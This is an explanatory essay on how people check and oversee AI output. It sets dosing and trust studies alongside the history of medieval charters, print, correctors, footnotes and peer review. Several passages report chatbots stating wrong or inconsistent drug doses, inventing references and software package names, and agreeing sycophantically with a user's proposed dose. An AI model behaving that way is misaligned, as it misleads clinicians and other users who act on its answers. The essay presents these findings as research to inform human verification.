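# How people come to check and oversee what machines produce

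## What checking and overseeing a machine's output involves

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write answers, drafts and computer code for people, and some carry out whole tasks. Most of these systems use large language models, programs that produce text in reply to a request. A chatbot is such a program with a conversation window. Someone has to decide what to accept from these systems, what to check and how to check it. Before chatbots existed, pilots had to decide when to believe an autopilot, and the researchers who studied them supplied some of the terms that people now apply to AI.

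A doctor might ask a chatbot how much of the antibiotic cefepime to give a patient whose kidneys are failing. The chatbot replies in seconds with a dose, an interval, a few lines of reasoning and a reference to a journal article. The doctor can accept the dose and prescribe it, or reject it and work from what she knows. She can also check it by opening the article, looking the drug up in the hospital's reference work or redoing the arithmetic. Or she can ask someone else, perhaps the ward pharmacist, who has the same choice to make but knows more about drugs.

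Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026), in *User Beware*, put almost this question to six free chatbots between July and September 2025, along with two harder ones about children on dialysis. The doses agreed with the team's reading of the medical literature 63% of the time on average, ranging from 28% for the worst chatbot to 94% for the best. In the most extreme case, one investigator asked one chatbot the same question three times, and the highest daily dose it gave was eleven times the lowest. Some of the references did not exist, and only 37% of the answers included any acknowledgement of uncertainty. Newer models have since replaced most of these, so the percentages are dated, but there is still nothing on the screen to show the doctor whether a dose is good or bad.

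Verification means testing a particular output against something other than that output, such as a source, a calculation or a trial run. A doctor can verify a chatbot's answer by opening the article it cites and checking that the article concerns patients like hers. Rereading the chatbot's reasoning or noticing that it gives a reference does not count as verification.

Nobody can check everything a machine produces in bulk. An office that has a model draft a thousand letters may read fifty of them at random. The office can use this sample to estimate how often the letters go wrong, but not to tell which of the unread letters contain errors. It can also easily miss rare mistakes. If ten of the thousand letters contain a serious error, a random fifty will include none of them about 60% of the time.

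An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or an email account, with little instruction between steps. A mistake in an early step carries over into later ones, and some steps, like sending a payment, are hard to undo. The supervisor therefore has to notice trouble in time and be able to act on it. This is called oversight, which means watching a system's work over time with the power to correct, stop or reject it. A supervisor may verify single steps or sample them along the way, but someone who can only read the log afterwards is not overseeing the agent in this sense.

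### Trust and reliance

Reliance means acting on an output, whatever one believes about it. Trust is the expectation that a system's output will be right or useful. The two usually go together, but not always. A doctor on a night shift may doubt the chatbot's dose and still use it because she has no time to check it. Her colleague may trust the dose but not act on it because the hospital requires a pharmacist's signature first. A questionnaire about trust would rank the colleague higher, even though only the first doctor relied on the chatbot.

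Careful experiments measure trust and reliance separately. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer already on the page. Three of those answers were wrong. Participants could search the web or consult other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. The team measured trust with four questionnaire items, and reliance by whether participants chose the chatbot's answer and whether their choice was correct.

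Participants whose trust in the chatbot was one standard deviation higher had an estimated odds of a correct answer about 1.7 times as high when the chatbot was right, and about 0.7 times as high when it was wrong. When the team pooled all the questions, these effects cancelled out and trust seemed to make no difference to accuracy. Participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the task, so the session itself may have affected their trust scores. The chatbot was also wrong half the time, which is artificial.

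Users need calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how reliable the system is on the task at hand. This is difficult because reliability can change from one case to the next. *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, which used data from real elderly patients, found quality scores between −19.0% and 95.2% depending on the chatbot. The answers got worse as kidney function fell and the number of medicines grew, so a doctor who learned to trust a chatbot on easy cases would trust it too much on hard ones.

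People try to judge which questions are too hard for the machine. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants disagreed with the chatbot more often when they thought a question was difficult for it. This made them more accurate when the chatbot was wrong and less accurate when it was right. Many participants did not adjust their checking from question to question, with 82 people consulting sources other than AI on every question and 63 on none.

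Human factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, use two terms for excessive trust in machines. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion over other available evidence, as when a doctor prescribes the dose a chatbot suggests despite evidence against it in the patient's chart. Complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that has usually worked, as when the doctor stops looking at the chart after the chatbot has given forty good answers.

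### Four outcomes and how to count them

An output is right or wrong, and the user accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes, two of which are mistakes. Overreliance is accepting a wrong output, and its rate is the share of wrong outputs that the user accepts. Underreliance is rejecting a right output, and its rate is the share of right outputs that the user rejects, so the two rates have different denominators.

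Suppose a user works through 100 outputs, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong:

| | User accepts | User rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is right | 88 | 2 | 90 |
| Output is wrong | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

The user accepted 7 of the 10 wrong outputs, an overreliance rate of 70%, and rejected 2 of the 90 right ones, an underreliance rate of about 2%. The user's other 91 decisions were sound: accepting 88 right outputs and rejecting 3 wrong ones.

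The user made the right decision on 91 of the 100 outputs, only one more than if they had accepted everything unread. They caught three errors but also rejected two good outputs. Of the 95 outputs they accepted, 7 (7.4%) are wrong, compared with 10% if they had checked nothing.

Overall accuracy also depends on how often the machine is right. If only 50 of the 100 outputs were right and the user kept the same two rates, the number of sound decisions would fall to about 64, though the user would be no worse at telling good outputs from bad. In that case, the user would make 14 more sound decisions than someone who accepted every output. Overall accuracy alone therefore cannot show how well a person catches errors. It has to be reported with the two rates and the number of wrong outputs, because a rate based on ten errors is imprecise. People also tend to miss a larger share of errors when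 errors are rare.

A related measure is people's accuracy on the items the machine gets wrong. This is stricter than counting how often they reject the machine's wrong answers, because a doctor may rightly reject a suggested dose and then prescribe a different wrong one. When there are only two possible answers, the two measures are the same, since rejecting the wrong answer leaves only the right one.

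The pattern in the invented example also appears in real data. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual questions and AI agents' plans. The most common answer among three raters was right on 62.5% of items when people worked alone, and on 61.7% or 64.5% when a model helped them, depending on the kind of help. These overall figures don't show how the effect differed between items. On those the model got wrong when it worked alone, human accuracy fell from about 36% to about 21% with either kind of help, while on those it got right, human accuracy rose. The researchers present these as observational comparisons, so the help may not account for the whole drop.

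All of this assumes that somebody knows which outputs are right. In the antibiotic study, Hambrick and colleagues compared the doses with both their own consensus on the literature and Lexicomp, a drug reference that hospitals commonly use. One chatbot, Claude, gave doses that matched the consensus in 69% of cases and Lexicomp in 28%. A user who followed Claude's advice would therefore look fairly safe when judged by the consensus but badly overreliant when judged by Lexicomp.

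### Why a fluent answer can be false

*A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, describes two stages in training a language model. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning, often with people's ratings of its answers, then trains it to follow instructions and be helpful. The second stage also tends to produce sycophancy, a habit of agreeing with the user. This is a problem for a doctor who mentions the dose she has in mind when asking for an opinion, because the model may simply agree with her.

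Neither stage requires the program to look up a fact before stating it. The output is a plausible continuation of the text, and a false sentence can be as plausible as a true one. *Performance comparison of large language models for medication counseling* reports that a chatbot, asked whether patients can take the HIV drug rilpivirine with antacids, advised a gap of two hours, although clinical guidelines require four.

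Researchers call such confident, plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, offer a mathematical account of where they come from. Any model that writes answers can also serve as a judge of answers: count an answer as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. Now test that judge on a mixture, half valid answers and half errors. The paper proves that

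error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous answers that are possible, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities stray from the frequencies in its training text. Both corrections are often small. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates to one right one, and pre-training pushes δ down. So wherever a model cannot tell true from false, it will also write falsehoods.

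A model can learn spelling and grammar from examples because they follow patterns, but arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern. For such facts, researchers have shown that the error rate after pre-training is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. They built on Alan Turing's method of using the number of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because those appear many times. Fluent prose can therefore still contain wrong answers about rare facts, even though the same training produced both.

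The proof covers an idealised model before fine-tuning, and it does not explain every error. Models are well known for inventing references, although the argument implies that references should be fairly safe because publications usually appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this is because a neural network stores titles less well than a database does.

Later training removes many errors, and the team attributes those that survive to the way developers score models. Most popular tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. If a wrong answer instead lost L points, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeded L/(1 + L), which is 50% for a penalty of one point and 90% for a penalty of nine. The argument is persuasive but incomplete, because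 users also dislike systems that keep declining to answer, and a change in scoring would not alter that.

How often current systems err depends heavily on the task. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, four leading models of late 2025 answered between 28% and 47% of them wrongly, by subtraction from the scores that Kalai and colleagues report. AA-Omniscience is a test of expert knowledge from Artificial Analysis (2025), an organisation that compares AI models. Its index adds one point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives zero when the model declines to answer. In early September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, and an index of 43, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. These scores imply that it answered about 24% of the questions wrongly and declined to answer about 9%.

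The same test has a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. For Claude Fable 5.1 the rate is roughly 73%, which is far more alarming than 24%, though both figures come from the same set of answers. A small model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. This means it declined almost every question it could not answer correctly, but it may still have known little.

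Hallucination rates can be much lower on narrower tasks. AI models sometimes make up the names of software packages, so programmers who use them risk trying to install packages that do not exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five recent models and found that 3.63% to 5.02% of the package names they mentioned were made up. The share of responses containing a made-up name ranged from 2.15% to 3.39%. The model with the highest rate by name had the lowest rate by response, mainly because it refused nearly a third of the requests. In *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026), a test of advice on stroke care, graders counted no hallucinations from five of the models examined in June 2026, compared with nine from OpenAI's o3 in October 2025.

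## How written and printed texts came to be trusted

A reader cannot tell from a chatbot's prose whether the answer is right. Readers of parchment and early printed books had a similar problem, and they took centuries to settle on reasons for believing one text and doubting another. Most of those reasons depended on who had witnessed, sealed or printed a text, or read it over beforehand, rather than on its wording.

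The best-known early complaint about writing comes from Plato's *Phaedrus*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC. In it, Socrates tells of an Egyptian god, Theuth, who offers King Thamus the invention of letters as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that people will instead trust the marks and stop exercising their memories, and that pupils who read widely without a teacher will seem wise while knowing very little. An English translation is available on Perseus, an online library of classical texts.

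Socrates adds an objection of his own that has more to do with checking. He compares written words to figures in a painting, which look alive but stay silent when someone questions them. A reader who wants to know what a sentence means, or how the author knows it, gets the same sentence again. The text also reaches people who cannot understand it, and the author is usually not there to defend it. In conversation a listener can keep pressing the speaker. (A chatbot does reply to questions, though the replies come from the same program as the answer in doubt.)

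Phaedrus suspects Socrates of making up the Egyptian story. Socrates replies that people were once content to listen to an oak or a rock, provided it spoke the truth, whereas Phaedrus wants to know who is speaking and where he comes from. The rebuke is fair in principle, but someone who cannot test a claim can judge it by little except its source. Much of what later readers did to make documents trustworthy was finding out who wrote them.

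### Charters, knives and seals

*From Memory to Written Record*, by the historian Michael Clanchy, first published in 1979, traces how people in England came to accept documents as proof between the Norman Conquest of 1066 and the death of Edward I in 1307.

At the start of that period, a sworn jury's verdict about who owned a piece of land overrode all other proof, including any document. The jurors were local men who swore in public, on the Gospels or on saints' relics. They might look at old charters, which recorded grants of land or rights, but they gave their verdict aloud, and a clerk wrote it down in Latin only afterwards. Domesday Book, the survey of English landholding, applied this procedure to most of the country in 1086. Its makers probably heard more than 60,000 witnesses, so even the most imposing written record in England drew its authority from speech. When property at Ely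 came into dispute after a rebellion in 1071, William the Conqueror wanted to question the people behind the record. He told his archbishop to find out who had had the abbey's lands written down and sworn to, who had sworn, and who had heard them.

People also kept objects as evidence. Durham Cathedral still has the broken knife with which Stephen de Bulmer marked a gift in the mid-twelfth century. A small parchment label hanging from its handle gives the details. Clanchy points out in *Tenacious Letters* that the label is the better record, yet somebody kept the knife, probably because people at the time considered it at least as important. For a traditionalist, the best evidence was a man's own word, given in front of reliable witnesses. Next came a messenger carrying his master's ring or knife, and then writing. Even churchmen, who could read, might agree. In a dispute at Canterbury in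 1102, one party held that the bare word of three bishops counted for more than letters from the pope, which they called "sheepskins blackened with ink and weighted with a little lump of lead".

This was a reasonable position for most people. Anyone present could see a donor hand over a knife or cut a piece of turf, and could testify to it later. Only the clergy and a few others could read a Latin charter, so everybody else had to trust the reader as well as the document. A doubter also had little to check in early charters, since many lacked a date, a place of issue and the name of the scribe.

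Charter writers responded by combining several guarantees. One charter for Sele Priory, a monastery in Sussex, had a seal, two hand-drawn crosses and a list of witnesses, and the parties also laid a Gospel book on the altar. Another, from the 1150s, opens with a statement that memory is unstable and needs the support of writing. Clanchy reads such openings as a sign that the public still needed convincing.

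Seals helped because people who could read took them as a guarantee that a document was authentic, while those who could not still recognized them as a token of their owner, like his ring. Princes and barons used seals in the twelfth century, and burgesses and even some peasants did in the thirteenth, although Henry II's chief minister, Richard de Luci, had sneered at the idea of every petty knight owning one. But wax breaks and falls off. The system in southern Europe seems better. Notaries there signed documents and copied their terms into registers, so a later reader could check a document against the register.

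English monks kept copies too, but for different reasons. They had long recorded grants in Gospel books, perhaps because a holy book was a safe place and perhaps because its holiness might pass to the grant. This habit led to the cartulary, a book of copied charters, in the eleventh and twelfth centuries. Monks did not always keep the original after copying it, whereas a modern archivist would consider the original more important than the copy.

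Courts gradually came to require written proof. Under Henry II (1154–1189), judges began refusing to consider symbolic objects other than sealed writings, according to *Methods of authentication before manuscript signatures*. From the thirteenth century, a plaintiff in the common-law courts needed written evidence of an agreement. When Edward I's lawyers later demanded that lords prove their rights, they accepted only documents. Earl Warenne is supposed to have waved a rusty sword at the judges and declared it his warrant. According to the website Medieval Writing, the story reflects the older way of thinking but probably didn't literally happen.

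The new rule was unfair to anyone whose ancestors had received land without a charter, and it rewarded forgery. In 1238 an archdeacon told the pope that the church of Canterbury practised every kind of forgery. Some forgers were otherwise scrupulous, and Clanchy argues that they believed they were renewing a donor's real wishes in a form the courts would now accept. The abbot of Chertsey successfully used a forged charter against Edward's lawyers. *The evolution of forgery in the twelfth century* repeats Clanchy's view that English forgery peaked in the century after 1066, when old monasteries had to persuade new rulers of their privileges. The University of Exeter's *Forgery of official documents by monks was rife across medieval Europe* reports that the historian Levi Roach found forgery by monks across much of Europe from the tenth century on, and that he too links it to the growing importance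 of the written word.

For centuries, hardly anybody knew how to expose a forgery from the document itself. The Donation of Constantine, in which the emperor Constantine supposedly gave the pope authority over the western Roman Empire, existed by the ninth century. In 1440 the Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla showed that its Latin could not have come from Constantine's time. General rules for telling genuine charters from false ones came only in 1681, in a treatise by the French monk Jean Mabillon.

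Officials were also slow to consult the documents they had. In *Toward a Usable Archival Past*, a review of the second edition of Clanchy's book, O'Toole (1995) notes that more than two centuries passed before people commonly looked things up in Domesday Book. In 1184 Pope Lucius III complained that his office could not remember what its own letters said, and that petitioners might trick it into contradicting itself. The first deliberate search of English records to settle a current question seems to date from 1291, when Edward I looked for proof that he was overlord of Scotland but didn't find it.

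Clanchy's account needs some qualification. His third edition describes written English as the routine language of government under the last Anglo-Saxon kings, so part of the distrust of documents after the Conquest came from Norman landlords who could not understand them. Jarrett (2019), in *Ceremony, charters and social memory*, adds that historians now accept that written record-keeping in Europe continued after the fall of Rome. He draws on charters from Catalonia, where a crowd might gather to hear one read aloud, and argues elsewhere that such a reading gave the community a memory of the transaction, much as depositing a deed did in a Roman city. On this view, people trusted speech and writing together, so a sharp contrast between them is misleading. The English evidence, including the Sele charter, fits this view rather well.

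### Whether the press fixed the text

Johannes Gutenberg was printing with movable type in Mainz by the early 1450s. Historians disagree about how readers received the new books. Clark, in *Introduction*, from a collection of essays on print, argues that readers accepted them quickly because they looked just like the old ones. The journalist Jeff Jarvis, in the World Economic Forum's *The Gutenberg Parenthesis*, maintains that at first people did not trust print at all because they could not tell where it came from. He is referring to pamphlets, which anybody could print, so Clark's claim about books and his about pamphlets may both be true. Some readers also had practical doubts. In the 1490s Johannes Trithemius, a German abbot, advised monks to copy printed books by hand onto parchment because he expected it to last a thousand years and paper two hundred at most.

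The standard case for print as a turning point is Elizabeth Eisenstein's *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). It argues that every scribe copying by hand could introduce new errors, so the accuracy of a scientific work depended on who had copied it, and there were few copies to compare. A press could produce hundreds of nearly identical copies. Scholars in different cities could then discuss the same page, notice the same mistake and report it, and the next edition could correct it. Because so many copies survived, each generation could improve on the work of the last instead of hunting for scattered pieces of it. Eisenstein called this property fixity and, in a passage that A Working Library reproduces, described it as "a basic prerequisite for the rapid advancement of learning".

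Eisenstein's argument applies even to inaccurate first editions, because when an error appears in every copy, every reader can at least find and discuss it.

In *The Nature of the Book* (1998), a study mainly of seventeenth-century London, Adrian Johns argued that printing did not by itself make texts reliable. He found a trade full of piracy, which meant reprinting someone else's book without permission, often badly. After Galileo published his telescopic drawings of the moon in 1610, other printers copied them quickly and carelessly, and for much of the century readers had trouble finding a reliable edition. Isaac Newton's *Principia* (1687) was printed well, but that took close supervision of a printer who was also producing less scholarly titles. For Johns, a book's credibility depended on people: printers and booksellers with reputations to protect, the guild that policed them, the licensers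 who approved texts before publication, and readers who learned whom to believe. Johns (2006) described uniformity as something people achieved with the press, rather than something the press supplied from the start.

The historians Eisenstein and Johns debated each other in the *American Historical Review* in February 2002. Eisenstein (2002) wrote first, in *An Unacknowledged Revolution Revisited*, and Johns (2002) replied in *How to Acknowledge a Revolution*. *Analytical Intellectual Biography of Elizabeth L. Eisenstein* (Williams, 2004) quotes both at length. Eisenstein granted that Johns's book was impressive in many respects and that they agreed more than some reviewers had suggested. But she accused him of skipping over centuries and conflating fifteenth-century print shops with the steam-driven industry of the nineteenth. She argued that a major change has consequences that historians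 still have to reckon with, whether or not they pay attention to them.

Johns agreed that the beginning of print culture was one of the most important episodes in Western history, and he presented his book as a supplement to hers. But he still maintained that her approach had faults that were hard to fix from within, and that it did not fit newer research on how people actually read. He had already argued in his book that print preserves things only when people use it in particular ways.

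Eisenstein and Johns were partly arguing from different evidence. Eisenstein synthesized other scholars' research, focusing on Latin-reading elites in several countries, and compared printed books with the manuscripts that came before them. Johns studied particular authors and shops, mostly from a century or more after the printing revolution she described, and compared printed books with the reliability people now expect. A pirated edition of Galileo that looks poor by modern standards might look tolerable beside a manuscript. Both used the astronomer Tycho Brahe as an example, Eisenstein to show what a scholar could do with stable printed texts, and Johns to show how much trouble Brahe had controlling his own.

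Stallybrass reports that most specialists think Johns's book finally discredited Eisenstein's thesis. Yet Johns conceded in 2006 that his side had produced nothing to rival her account of the whole period. There is also statistical evidence that print mattered. *How the medium shapes the message* (Jara-Figueroa, Yu and Hidalgo, 2017) compared 5,335 European cities and found that those with a press before 1500 went on to produce more famous scientists and artists, though not more famous political leaders. Because rich cities might have attracted both presses and talent, the paper used each city's distance from Mainz to isolate the effect of printing, assuming that distance affected fame only through the press. The result cannot settle the dispute, because more scientists could have come from fixed texts, as Eisenstein thought, or simply from cheaper and more plentiful ones.

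Johns has the better case on the narrower matter of trust. A buyer in 1620 with a bad copy of Galileo's picture of the moon could not have told from the page that it was bad. On Eisenstein's argument, the buyer could then find another copy and compare the two.

### Who did the checking

Printers employed correctors from the first decades of the trade. A corrector compared a trial sheet, the proof, with the author's manuscript, sometimes while an assistant read the manuscript aloud. He caught misread letters, missing words and lines in the wrong order. Checking whether the author was right was not part of his job, although learned correctors sometimes questioned whether a passage made sense.

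The work was not very orderly. *Bibliography and the Sociology of Texts* (McKenzie, 1999) draws on the late seventeenth-century accounts of Cambridge University Press to describe how correctors, typesetters and pressmen handled several books at once, with the balance of work changing from day to day. London printers commonly split one book among several shops, so a book might be printed without any one corrector seeing all of it. Pressmen also kept printing while the corrector read. When he found a mistake, they changed the type and carried on, but they still used the faulty sheets because paper was expensive. Copies of the 1623 First Folio of Shakespeare's plays therefore differ, depending on which sheets went into each.

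Some errors got past everyone in the shop. In 1631 the king's printers in London produced a Bible that left the word "not" out of the commandment against adultery. The sentence was still grammatical, so a reader could spot the mistake only by already knowing the commandment or checking another Bible. The authorities fined the printers £300.

A book could include a list of errata, mistakes noticed before it went on sale. The humanist scholar Erasmus was already including such lists in the early sixteenth century. They gave the page, the wrong reading and the right one, often with a request that the reader correct the text in pen. Eisenstein treated them as evidence for her case, since such a list would make no sense for manuscripts, in which each copy has its own errors on its own pages. They also support Johns, because the book was sold with errors that the buyer had to correct.

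Title pages took somewhat longer to become normal. Manuscripts had usually begun with the text itself, and so did most of the earliest printed books. The Mainz Psalter of 1457 was the first printed book to give its date and its printers' names, in a note at the end. By the 1520s most printers put the title at the front, usually with an imprint, a line giving the place, the year and the printer or bookseller. Buyers could use the imprint to see who was responsible for a book, but not whether its text had errors. In London they could also judge a book by the neighbourhood where it was sold, since the most reputable shops stood around St Paul's Churchyard and people went further out for illicit books. But anybody could print a false name. From 1660 publishers of risky books in French credited many of them to a fictitious Pierre Marteau of Cologne.

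England's Licensing Act of 1662 required printers to identify themselves and to get approval before publication. The licensers were looking for sedition and heresy, so their approval was poor evidence that a book was accurate, and the system lapsed in 1695. Learned societies adopted licensing for a different purpose. *The Royal Society and the Profession of Knowledge*, by kfitz, quotes Johns's explanation that writers could protect their credit by forming a group that licensed its own books, or by starting a learned periodical with rules that limited what printers and booksellers could do. The title page of the *Principia* carries the permission of Samuel Pepys, then president of the Royal Society, London's scientific academy.

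Footnotes moved some of the checking to the reader. Medieval scholars had written comments in margins for centuries, but notes that tell the reader exactly where a claim comes from became common only later. Pierre Bayle's *Historical and Critical Dictionary* of 1697 is a major early example, with a thin line of text above columns of notes in which Bayle quoted his sources and corrected other people's mistakes. The first volume of Edward Gibbon's history of the Roman Empire appeared in 1776 with its notes at the back. The philosopher David Hume complained, and later editions moved them to the foot of the page. During the nineteenth century, professional historians came to require such references. A reader who follows a precise reference can catch an author who has misquoted a source, misread it or made it up.

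Peer review, in which other specialists read a work before publication, took the longest to develop. The Royal Society's secretary, Henry Oldenburg, launched the journal *Philosophical Transactions* in 1665. The society's council ordered that some members look over each issue first, but Oldenburg largely chose the contents himself. In 1752 the society set up a committee to vote on papers, and in the early 1830s it began asking individual referees for written reports.

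Such reports can expose faulty reasoning that no corrector or licenser would have seen. In 1936 Albert Einstein sent the American journal *Physical Review* a paper arguing that gravitational waves do not exist. The editor sent it to a referee, who found a mistake. Einstein, who was not used to having his papers refereed, withdrew it in annoyance, then published a corrected version elsewhere with the opposite conclusion. Referees are much less likely to catch invented data, because they do not usually repeat experiments. Many journals let their editors decide whether to publish a paper well into the twentieth century, and *Nature* did not send every research paper to outside referees until 1973.

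## How the authority of a model's answer compares with that of print

Literate societies took centuries to settle on reasons for believing a text, but a child comes to treat print as special at about the time she learns to read. Einav, Robinson and Fox (2013), in *Take it as read*, gave 89 children aged three to six a puzzle in which two dolls disagreed about which picture matched an unfamiliar word. One doll read its answer aloud from a printed label, while the other had no print. Children who could already read a little consistently sided with the doll that had the label. Those who could not read showed no clear preference, although they had presumably watched adults consult print all their lives.

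When the same doll later made a claim without any print, the early readers stopped favouring it. They seemed to understand that getting one piece of information from the label had not made the doll knowledgeable in general.

In England children start formal reading lessons at four or five, so it is hard to tell whether reading or school produces the preference for print. Norwegian children start in the year they turn six, and some can already read by then. Einav, Rydland and colleagues (2018), in *Children's trust in print*, therefore repeated the puzzle with 96 children in Norway. The experimenter gave one doll a strip of animal pictures with names underneath and the other a strip with rows of stars. When asked to find the "koba", one doll pointed to a platypus and the other to an elephant mouse. The strips were upside down to the child, who could see the print but not read it. Each child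 judged two such disagreements, so a child who guessed would choose the doll with print once on average.

The six-year-olds, who could all read and were finishing their first year of school, sided with print well above chance, but the four- and five-year-olds did not. Unexpectedly, the 20 five-year-olds who had learned to read a little before starting school averaged only 1.20, which did not differ reliably from guessing or from the 0.83 average of the five-year-olds who could not read.

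The researchers suggest that lessons at school may be necessary as well as the ability to read. A teacher puts a word under a picture of the thing it names, so the first print that children read is nearly always true, while speech is full of mistakes and jokes. But *Children's trust in print* acknowledges that the group was small. The gap between 1.20 and 0.83 is also in the direction we would expect if reading alone had a small effect, and the six-year-olds were older as well as schooled. The experiment is a reason to take school seriously as a possible cause, but it is not strong evidence that school is one.

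Trusting print over speech doesn't help a child choose between two texts. Einav, Levey and colleagues (2020), in *Epistemic vigilance online*, gave 48 English children aged eight to ten pairs of printed webpages. One page in each pair contained three obvious errors, and the two pages gave different answers to questions the children couldn't answer for themselves. The children favoured the accurate page only when the errors in the other were spelling mistakes. One child reasoned that "a grown-up can spell but a child can't". When the errors were factual, such as a claim that polar bears have stripy fur, the children believed the inaccurate page's other claims about as often as the accurate page's. Yet they found most of the errors once the researchers asked them to look. Each kind of error appeared with only one topic, so the topics may have affected the result. If the children were relying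 on spelling, that habit will not protect them from chatbots, which seldom misspell anything.

Teenagers did better in a similar test by Brown and Gummerum (2025), *Trust issues*, which included 153 people aged 11 to 16 and 222 aged 16 to 20. The older group took more of their answers from the accurate pages, particularly when the other page contained errors of meaning rather than spelling. Some of the older group were undergraduates, so education may explain part of the difference. Asking participants first to judge whether some headlines were true, so that they would think about accuracy, made no significant difference.

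### Where a textbook gets its authority

The psychologist David Olson argued that textbooks have authority because writing separates words from the person who produced them. A pupil who hears a claim from a teacher can ask how she knows, or suspect her of bias. A sentence in a textbook seems to come from nobody, so the pupil has nobody to argue with and the sentence appears beyond criticism. Socrates complained that written words cannot answer questions, and on Olson's account this is partly why people defer to them.

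Luke, de Castell and Luke replied that schools and teachers give textbooks their authority. Hunsberger (1989), in *Students and Textbooks*, develops this idea by arguing that any text, whether a novel or a laboratory guide, becomes a textbook once a teacher assigns it. Teachers decide what the class reads and ask pupils to prove their points by citing it. Textbooks also contain comprehension questions, which work only when readers have to answer them, since those who are free to choose rarely write out the answers. Pupils who have learned to believe both the book and the teacher don't know what to do when the two disagree, and Hunsberger blames teachers who have never shown them.

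Hunsberger also observes that textbooks are formal, avoid personal views and often read like the work of a committee, which fits Olson's explanation. The two accounts are compatible, but the one based on schools seems to explain more. Junk mail is as detached from any speaker as a textbook, but hardly anyone considers it beyond criticism. The Norwegian experiment also supports the school-based account, though weakly.

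The dispute matters for chatbots because their answers are even more detached from any author than a textbook, which is the work of a committee. If Olson is right, people will tend to defer to these answers wherever they meet them, whereas if Luke, de Castell and Luke are right, deference depends more on who provides the chatbot. A pupil whose school supplies one, or a nurse whose hospital does, may then treat its answers much like an assigned book.

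### Which features give grounds for belief

A feature of a text gives grounds for belief if true texts have it more often than false ones. Otherwise it makes the text look credible without making it any more likely to be right. Print and chatbots differ on at least eight features:

| Feature | Printed book | Chatbot's answer | Grounds for belief, or only the look? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named author | Someone whose reputation suffers from errors | A company's brand | Grounds in print; a brand is evidence only about the average answer |
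| Selection before publication | An editor or referee may have read it | Developers test the model, but usually nobody reads the answer first | Grounds in print, as far as the reading went; weak grounds for a chatbot |
| Same copy for every reader | Largely | Often not | Grounds in print, once others have looked for errors; none for a chatbot |
| Trail to sources | Notes with page numbers | Sometimes links | Grounds in both, if the source exists and supports the claim |
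| Cost of production | High enough to make publishers choosy | Close to nothing | Weak grounds in print; only the look for a chatbot |
| Ability to answer back | None | Immediate | Grounds only if the reply contains something the user can check |
| Fluency | Common | Almost universal | Mostly the look in both |
| Adaptation to the reader | Little | Wording, and sometimes sources, change with the question | Only the look |

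An author's name is useful when the author has something to lose. A pharmacologist who publishes a dangerous dose may have to retract it in front of her colleagues. The company behind a chatbot also has a reputation, but it rests on millions of answers, so one wrong dose that nobody reports will hardly affect it.

The correctors and referees who read texts before publication missed many errors, but they had at least read each text. A developer's tests can show how often a model is right on a given kind of question, but nobody has read the particular answer before the user sees it. Some chatbots are exceptions. *Powering an AI Chatbot with Expert Sourcing to Support Credible Health Information* (2023) describes Jennifer, a chatbot that answered questions about COVID-19 using information supplied by experts. Participants found more correct answers with Jennifer than with a search engine, and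 they also trusted it more. Their extra trust had a basis, because people who knew the subject had helped select the information.

The benefit that Eisenstein saw in identical copies also depends on people finding and reporting mistakes. Chatbots may give different doses to people who ask the same question, as the antibiotic study found, so one user's correction is of little use to the next unless the company changes the model. Wikipedia falls somewhere between print and chatbots. Its text changes constantly, but readers see the same current page and can look up who changed what.

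Printers had to pay for paper and typesetting, which gave them some reason to be selective, though not enough to prevent many bad pamphlets. With a chatbot, that reason disappears. A user can request a thousand polished words as quickly as ten, so length and polish are no longer signs that somebody worked on the question.

### References that lead somewhere

References deserve more attention than the other features, because a reader can follow them to check whether a claim is true. Jing (2026), in *Traceable Scholarship*, argues that printed books had page numbers and digital documents had web addresses, whereas a model can produce scholarly-looking text that rests on no source. A researcher may then add references without checking whether they support the claims. Jing calls this "hallucination laundering", and the finished page looks just like one whose author started from the evidence.

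Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, is a large example of a machine supplying references. xAI's language model, Grok, writes the articles and assembles their references. Readers can suggest corrections but cannot edit the text. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026) compared 1,000 Grokipedia articles with Wikipedia's articles on the same subjects. The two sets together contained nearly 600,000 references.

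Grokipedia's articles have an average of about 258 references each, while Wikipedia's have about 337, although they are shorter. Grokipedia has roughly 21 references for every additional thousand words, with fairly little variation between articles, whereas Wikipedia's density varies a great deal. The researchers say the pattern is consistent with a mechanical quota, but they cannot confirm this because they cannot see how the system works. If there is a quota, the number of references that makes a Grokipedia article look thoroughly sourced mostly reflects the article's length.

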